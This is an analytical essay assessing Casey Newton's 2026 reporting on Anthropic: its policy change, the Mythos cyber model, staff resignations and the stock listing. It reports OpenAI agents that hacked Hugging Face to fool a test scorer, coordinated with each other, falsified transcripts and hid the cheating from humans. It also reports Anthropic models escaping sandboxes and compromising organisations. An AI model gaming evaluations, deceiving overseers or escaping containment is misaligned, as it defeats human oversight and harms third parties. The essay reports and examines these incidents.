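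Anthropic did drop a real commitment, though a weaker one than Newton suggested. The company had promised to stop if its safeguards fell behind, but had never promised not to build dangerous models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside the company, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Anthropic had also warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. Critics still objected to the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company had abandoned many of its previous commitments, and the organisers of a November 2026 statement against Anthropic cited the change too. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said Anthropic was shedding a "veneer of safety" that it had used to market itself.

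Newton did not explore how poorly the company's reasoning fits its stand against the Pentagon. Rivals had accepted the military's terms, and Anthropic refused anyway. The company could reply that it can refuse two uses and stay at the frontier, but that a long pause would make it fall behind. That reply is consistent with its founding thesis, but it suggests that Anthropic will keep its commitments most firmly when they don't threaten its competitive position.

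### Claude Mythos Preview

In late March Anthropic accidentally revealed a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, through a badly configured publishing system. It announced the model on 7 April and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. Instead, it gave access to more than 40 technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source code. Anthropic offered them $100 million in usage credits and gave another $4 million to open-source security. The credits are for Anthropic's own model, so they presumably cost the company less than their face value.

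Newton reported the company's claims the same day in Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*. Anthropic said Mythos had found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system designed for security, and another in FFmpeg, a video tool, that 5 million automated tests had missed. Mythos could also link several flaws in one program into a single attack. Anthropic said these skills came from general improvements in the model, not special training in hacking, so other labs would probably develop models with similar skills soon.

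Newton's summary was slightly too strong. He wrote that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws "in every major operating system and web browser". Anthropic claimed that Mythos had found thousands in total, including some in each of those systems. A reader pointed out the same slip in the comments below *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay by Bruce Schneier and David Lie.

Newton wrote that when AI labs make ominous statements about their own work, they can seem to be engaged in "a strange new form of marketing hype". For that reason, and because his fiancé's job gave him a conflict of interest, he wanted to know what other security experts thought. This was a sensible way to handle the conflict, since it gave readers a judgement that did not depend on his own.

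Newton's column contains less independent checking than its headline implies. Only Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook and Yahoo, gave him an independent assessment, calling Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary". Stamos is well qualified, but he works for a security company, and the column does not say whether he had tried the model. The other support came from companies taking part in the programme. Newton disclosed this and noted that his example, from Anthony Grieco of Cisco, came from a statement accompanying the announcement. Cisco had early access to the model and had joined the launch, so its praise adds little. Newton quoted no sceptic. On Hard Fork three days later, he joked that cybersecurity is "just kind of an alarmist profession", and that is a good reason to seek more than one independent assessment.

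In the Hard Fork episode *Anthropic’s Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026), the hosts rejected the idea that the restricted release was a marketing tactic. They argued that a company could face lawsuits and congressional hearings if amateurs used its product to break into other people's machines. They also thought giving $100 million in credits to a group that included competitors would be terrible marketing. They conceded that Anthropic might benefit, since its revenue had risen sharply after the Pentagon dispute. The liability argument is strong, but the one about credits is weaker, because free use of a model that nobody else can get is an effective way to win over large customers.

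### The two halves of Newton's verdict

Newton wrote that there was "a case to be made" that Glasswing was Anthropic's founding thesis in action, with a safety-focused lab reaching a dangerous capability first and using its lead to help defenders. He then called the premise "deeply uncomfortable", because it meant the only protection from dangerous models was to build them first, and Anthropic was building them with almost no regulation.

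He named two effects. The first was to centralise power, and he quoted the journalist Kelsey Piper's observation that a private company now held ways to break into almost every well-known piece of software. The second was to centralise risk, since thieves had a much stronger reason to steal the model. On the podcast he added that the thesis could become a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which a lab builds the dangerous thing to guide it safely and its innovations then leak to everyone else. He reminded listeners that nobody has to build these systems.

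Both halves can be true, and Newton did not try to say which matters more. The first depends on how many flaws defenders fix before attackers get similar tools, while the second holds even if Glasswing succeeds. Schneier and Lie came to a similar conclusion ten days later. They thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly, but objected that a private company was deciding on its own which critical systems got protection first.

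### Were reporters repeating talking points?

Schneier was harsher about the press. In *On Anthropic’s Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing*, published on 13 April, he called the announcement "very much a PR play" and complained that many reporters, whom he did not name, were "breathlessly repeating Anthropic's talking points". He also thought the people who were panicking were right about the underlying danger, though not necessarily about its timing.

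This charge applies only partly to Newton's column. He attributed the claims to Anthropic, raised the possibility of hype and criticised the programme's premise. But he did not ask several questions that would have tested the claims. Schneier and Lie wanted to know how often Mythos had raised false alarms, and they complained that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quoted a sceptic who asked what part humans had played in finding the flaws. Newton was already in touch with the company and could have asked it both questions that day.

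Independent tests later supported much of what Anthropic had claimed. Britain's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, found a step up over earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats two skills separately:

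- **Exploiting a known flaw.** Epoch AI combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure this skill, and estimated that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend. The plausible range ran from three months to thirteen.
- **Finding flaws.** Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organisations rose far above the 2025 level, by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Glasswing had also paid for a great deal more searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

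The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, got much less from Mythos. It found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than their existing tools. Epoch AI nevertheless thought Mythos raised fewer false alarms than earlier models, which partly answers Schneier and Lie, and concluded that the model's abilities were not just hype. The evidence was therefore stronger for the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks than for the old bugs that Newton and most other reporters led with.

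### Stamos's six months

Stamos told Newton that defenders had "something like six months" before open-weight models caught up at finding bugs. That would be about October 2026. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it privately, so criminals could use one without leaving traces for the police.

There seems to be no direct test of whether he was right. The security company AISLE reported that small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, which could mean the gap had already closed. But recognising a bug in a short passage is much easier than finding one in millions of lines of code, and a commenter on Schneier's blog objected that the researchers had told the models where to look. The commenter also said the models often reported flaws in code that was already fixed.

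The best open-weight models were still some months behind the leading closed ones in December 2026. Stamos had predicted only that they would match the closed models of April at finding bugs, and they might have done so. His estimate didn't cover exploiting bugs, where Mythos had the clearer lead. Anthropic itself kept this class of model from the public for less than six months. In June it announced Claude Fable 5 for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. People who download an open-weight model can remove such safeguards.

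## From the September 2026 resignations to the stock market listing

Newton's reporting on Claude Mythos dealt with what human hackers might do with a capable model. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. No one had told the agents to do this. The public argument that followed soon involved Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public.

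### The Hugging Face attack and the case for a slowdown

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, inside OpenAI. The company later let three outside researchers investigate, two from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, a safety group. Newton (2026) described their findings on 31 August in *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*. He began by correcting the claim in his earlier columns that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. They could already work out any answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work to check that they had found the answers in the intended way. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to learn enough about the scorer to fool it.

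The agents used message boards to coordinate, and some offered to end their own runs early for the good of the group. They also falsified transcripts of the commands they had run. The investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a human about cheating or hacking, but none did. The investigators relied on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to get through thousands of pages of transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

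Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR researchers, wrote afterwards that the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. There is no agreed scale for that distance, so the figure shows little beyond how alarmed she was. She also made a more useful forecast, that within six months, or by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents would probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside the company that built them.

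Newton's subtitle was "The AI industry is begging for a slowdown. Maybe we should listen?" He connected the findings to a debate about whether lawmakers should act quickly to create ways of pacing frontier development. He also pointed out that no law required OpenAI to publish so much detail. This is a strong argument for outside rules, since the public knows how badly the test went only because OpenAI chose to let the investigators in, and another company might not.

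The companies have offered less than "begging" suggests, though. A week later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, summarises him as promising that OpenAI will hold back further scaling on its own if it has to, but that it needs international coordination for safety limits to hold. Anthropic was more guarded in the share prospectus it filed in October. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic as agreeing to have outside evaluators work within the company, but as considering any further slowing worthwhile only if the whole industry joins in. On those terms, both companies can sincerely want a slowdown and still continue at full speed until someone else arranges one.

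### Coxon's accusation and Hubinger's reply

On 8 September Newton wrote about the warnings from OpenAI in a column whose subtitle called frontier labs "lousy messengers on AI safety" but said it would be foolish to ignore them. Moments before he sent out *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (Newton, 2026), a young researcher named Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post received 159 million views.

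Two days later, in *The AI safety vibe shift*, Newton admitted that it "initially did not make much of an impression on me". He put this down to the bubble he lives in. Coxon was not the first person to leave Anthropic over safety, and in February a safety researcher there had quit to study poetry. Newton did not connect his reaction to his fiancé's job, which he disclosed at the top of the column. But a personal tie can affect a reporter's coverage through familiarity, even when the reporter has no wish to be kind, and Newton deserves credit for telling readers that he had nearly missed the story.

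Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then replied publicly that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. He added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

Hubinger agreed with Coxon about the danger but not about Anthropic's conduct, since he wrote that he believed the company was trying its best. In *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Stanciuc (2026) introduces the reply by reporting simply that Hubinger said Coxon "is correct", which readers could easily take as agreement on both points. Newton quoted enough of the passage for readers to see the difference.

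Neither post contains much that an outsider could check. Coxon helped build the models, so he knew how fast the work was moving, but in the part Newton quotes he judges the companies and gives no new facts. Hubinger's 10% is a personal estimate. His admission that there is no plan is better evidence, because he is in charge of the relevant research and had nothing obvious to gain by saying it shortly before his employer sold shares. It is also more specific than any concession Newton and Roose are known to have got from Amodei in two interviews.

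### Flawed messengers in a changed mood

Newton noted, citing Nitasha Tiku of The Washington Post, that Hubinger had been posting warnings like this for years. Newton thought they had only now drawn 41 million views partly because Anthropic had become a $965 billion company heading for what might be the largest stock market listing ever. The other reasons he gave were a run of incidents, chiefly the attack on Hugging Face, and a general turn in public opinion against AI.

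A writer at the newsletter Interconnects gave a less flattering explanation, that fear sells. The writer saw Coxon's resignation as a fairly innocuous event that happened to come in a very different environment from earlier resignations. This view is compatible with Newton's account of why people were ready to listen, and it explains why the most frightening version spread furthest.

The valuation complicates Newton's argument. It shows that investors think AI is powerful, which makes warnings about it easier to take seriously, but it also gives Anthropic more to gain from making its technology sound powerful. Newton conceded that accusations of self-interest were reasonable.

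Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that such accusations are plainly false. He points out that the heads of these companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies to promote. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control at 10% or more. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the companies invented the danger, but it doesn't show that a company with sincere fears will ask for good laws. A draft bill of Anthropic's that leaked that autumn would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz was not sure it was better than passing nothing. Newton's milder position, that the suspicion is reasonable and the warnings still deserve a hearing, fits this evidence better than Alexander's.

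Newton gave Anthropic's own incidents much less coverage than the OpenAI attack, to which he had by then devoted at least three columns. In two sentences, he reported that Anthropic's models had broken out of their sandboxes, the sealed environments used for testing, and compromised at least three organisations, and that the company had hired METR to investigate. He linked to Anthropic's own account for the details. The OpenAI case was stranger and outsiders had documented it far better, so bias is not the only possible explanation. METR's findings should make a fairer comparison possible.

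Newton was pleased that some members of Congress were taking the risks seriously. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI work. Newton quoted Sanders as saying, "accurately", that technology companies were losing control of what they were building, though agreeing with that claim did not amount to endorsing the ban. He was unsure whether the bill had much chance of reaching President Trump's desk.

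### AI realism

Hard Fork ended a week later, and Newton and Roose left The New York Times to start their own company. Newton wrote in his farewell that they were steeped in Silicon Valley's founder culture and had found it "quite contagious". When Machine Gods launched in October, they published an essay about the approach they planned to take, which they call AI realism.

Newton and Roose promise "considered uncertainty" about AI, and say that neither a dystopia nor a utopia is inevitable. They contrast this approach with those of two camps. Sceptics such as Gary Marcus and Emily Bender start from the position that large language models have flaws that will keep them from ever approaching superintelligence. Accelerationists, above all the wing of the Republican Party around the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, want the government to push the technology forward as fast as possible. The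 hosts think self-interest influences both views, since an academic may have spent a career on another approach to AI, and an investor may own shares in companies that regulation would slow down.

They don't place themselves exactly halfway, writing that the people issuing warnings "have been right about a lot of things for a long time" and that they will report those warnings even when it is unpleasant. But they refuse to be "doomer journalists". In their experience, coverage that offers only panic makes people feel hopeless, so they also want to ask what could go right.

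They give no list of the warnings that came true. Newton had given one example in August, when he recalled interviewing Cotra and Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, at a conference three years earlier. Several of the scenarios the two had described have since happened. A sceptic of existential risk could accept this and still object that predicting deceptive software is much easier than predicting the end of humanity, and that being right about deceptive software is little evidence of being right about extinction. The record also needs to include failed predictions, such as Amodei's early dates for AI-written code.

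Marcus does not fit well in the camp they put him in. On 2 September, Marcus (2026) warned in *Red Alert* that OpenAI was experimenting with a technique that would make its models show less of their reasoning, and so make them harder to monitor. He thought better monitoring might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. Someone can doubt that these models will become superintelligent and still consider them dangerous, perhaps because they are unreliable and companies keep giving them more to do. AI realism would be more convincing if it accounted for that view.

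People who want harder scrutiny of the labs complain instead that Newton and Roose examine the motives of academics and investors, but sort the debate into two camps that leave out the labs and the people who want the labs to stop. The camps also leave out Newton and Roose themselves, who need guests from AI companies and now have a business to run. These critics also argue that whether a story makes listeners feel hopeless has no bearing on whether it is true.

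The hosts can partly answer this by pointing to their second episode, which they devoted to two safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired. But that episode, like the August columns, examined OpenAI. An equally long conversation with someone who had left Anthropic in anger would give listeners better evidence of how even-handed the hosts' approach is.

### What Anthropic told investors

A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so the document is a useful check on what its executives say elsewhere. After Reuters reported on Anthropic's prospectus in late September, Gruber (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s IPO Prospectus Is a Fucking Doozy* that the offering made sense only to people who believed the company was about to win a race to a godlike superintelligence. He compared them to religious believers waiting for the rapture. He also ridiculed the idea that a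 company with a reported net loss of $42 billion in 2025 had become profitable.

The full filing gave a more favorable picture of Anthropic than Gruber had, at least of its finances. Mowshowitz found that the company had taken in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. He attributed a headline loss of $80 billion to an accounting rule that required Anthropic to revalue certain notes as its share price rose. But he also put its commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion, which it can pay for only by growing very fast for years.

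He thought the prospectus played down the danger. It mentions existential risk briefly and treats alignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He saw recursive self-improvement, by contrast, as the core of the business plan, and Anthropic tells investors that without it the company will lose to its rivals. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an amended version in which the company warned that it "may imminently meet" its own policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI".

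Coxon had accused Anthropic of racing towards self-improving AI, and seven weeks later the company told investors that it had to reach it. The race is hard to dispute, but whether it is irresponsible depends on the company's founding thesis.

Many people worried that shareholders would make things worse. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form meant to keep short-term profit motives from affecting its safety priorities. In June SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reported that a listing would probably make the company choose between putting shareholders' interests ahead of its mission and adopting a dual-class structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Anthropic chose something like a dual-class structure. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely. With the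 employees' support, they can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to guard the mission. The trust takes charge only after enough founders have left.

Outside investors will therefore find it hard to vote Amodei out for being too cautious, and nobody can easily overrule the founders if they are not cautious enough. The founders can still feel commercial pressure, because Anthropic must pay its computing bills whatever its share structure, and a falling share price makes employees poorer.

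### The listing

As the listing approached, some prominent figures in AI safety openly broke with Anthropic. Nolan (2026) writes in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that the company had counted the AI safety community among its closest allies for most of its history, but that these critics now see it as a threat. Anthropic's own prospectus warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", so the two sides disagree mainly about whether Anthropic is adding to the danger.

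Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading. By the time Nolan described the day for Fortune nine days later, its value had fallen closer to $1 trillion. Daniela Amodei told the audience at the Nasdaq in New York that a "safety-first" culture set the company apart. More than 100 protesters, including Coxon, stood outside its San Francisco headquarters and demanded a ban on recursive self-improvement.

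Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic is "the most likely company to get everyone killed". His account is second-hand, and he has co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards for AI companies, but it shows how bitter the break has become. Nolan also spoke to three former employees and two other people familiar with the company, who said it had at times struggled to keep its safety culture as it grew to more than 5,000 staff. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic remained true to its vision. These sources are anonymous and could have grievances, but their account is the closest thing so far to inside evidence of how growth has affected the company.

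In their NPR segment the day after the listing, Newton and Roose looked back on the small company they had first known. Few reporters can compare that company with today's Anthropic from memory, and a short radio segment has limited room. But Fortune's sources were worried about the company's growth from fewer than 200 people to more than 5,000, and NPR's written summary focuses on how odd the early company was, with little about whether its caution could last. No column by Newton on the listing has surfaced, though he may well have written one for paying subscribers.
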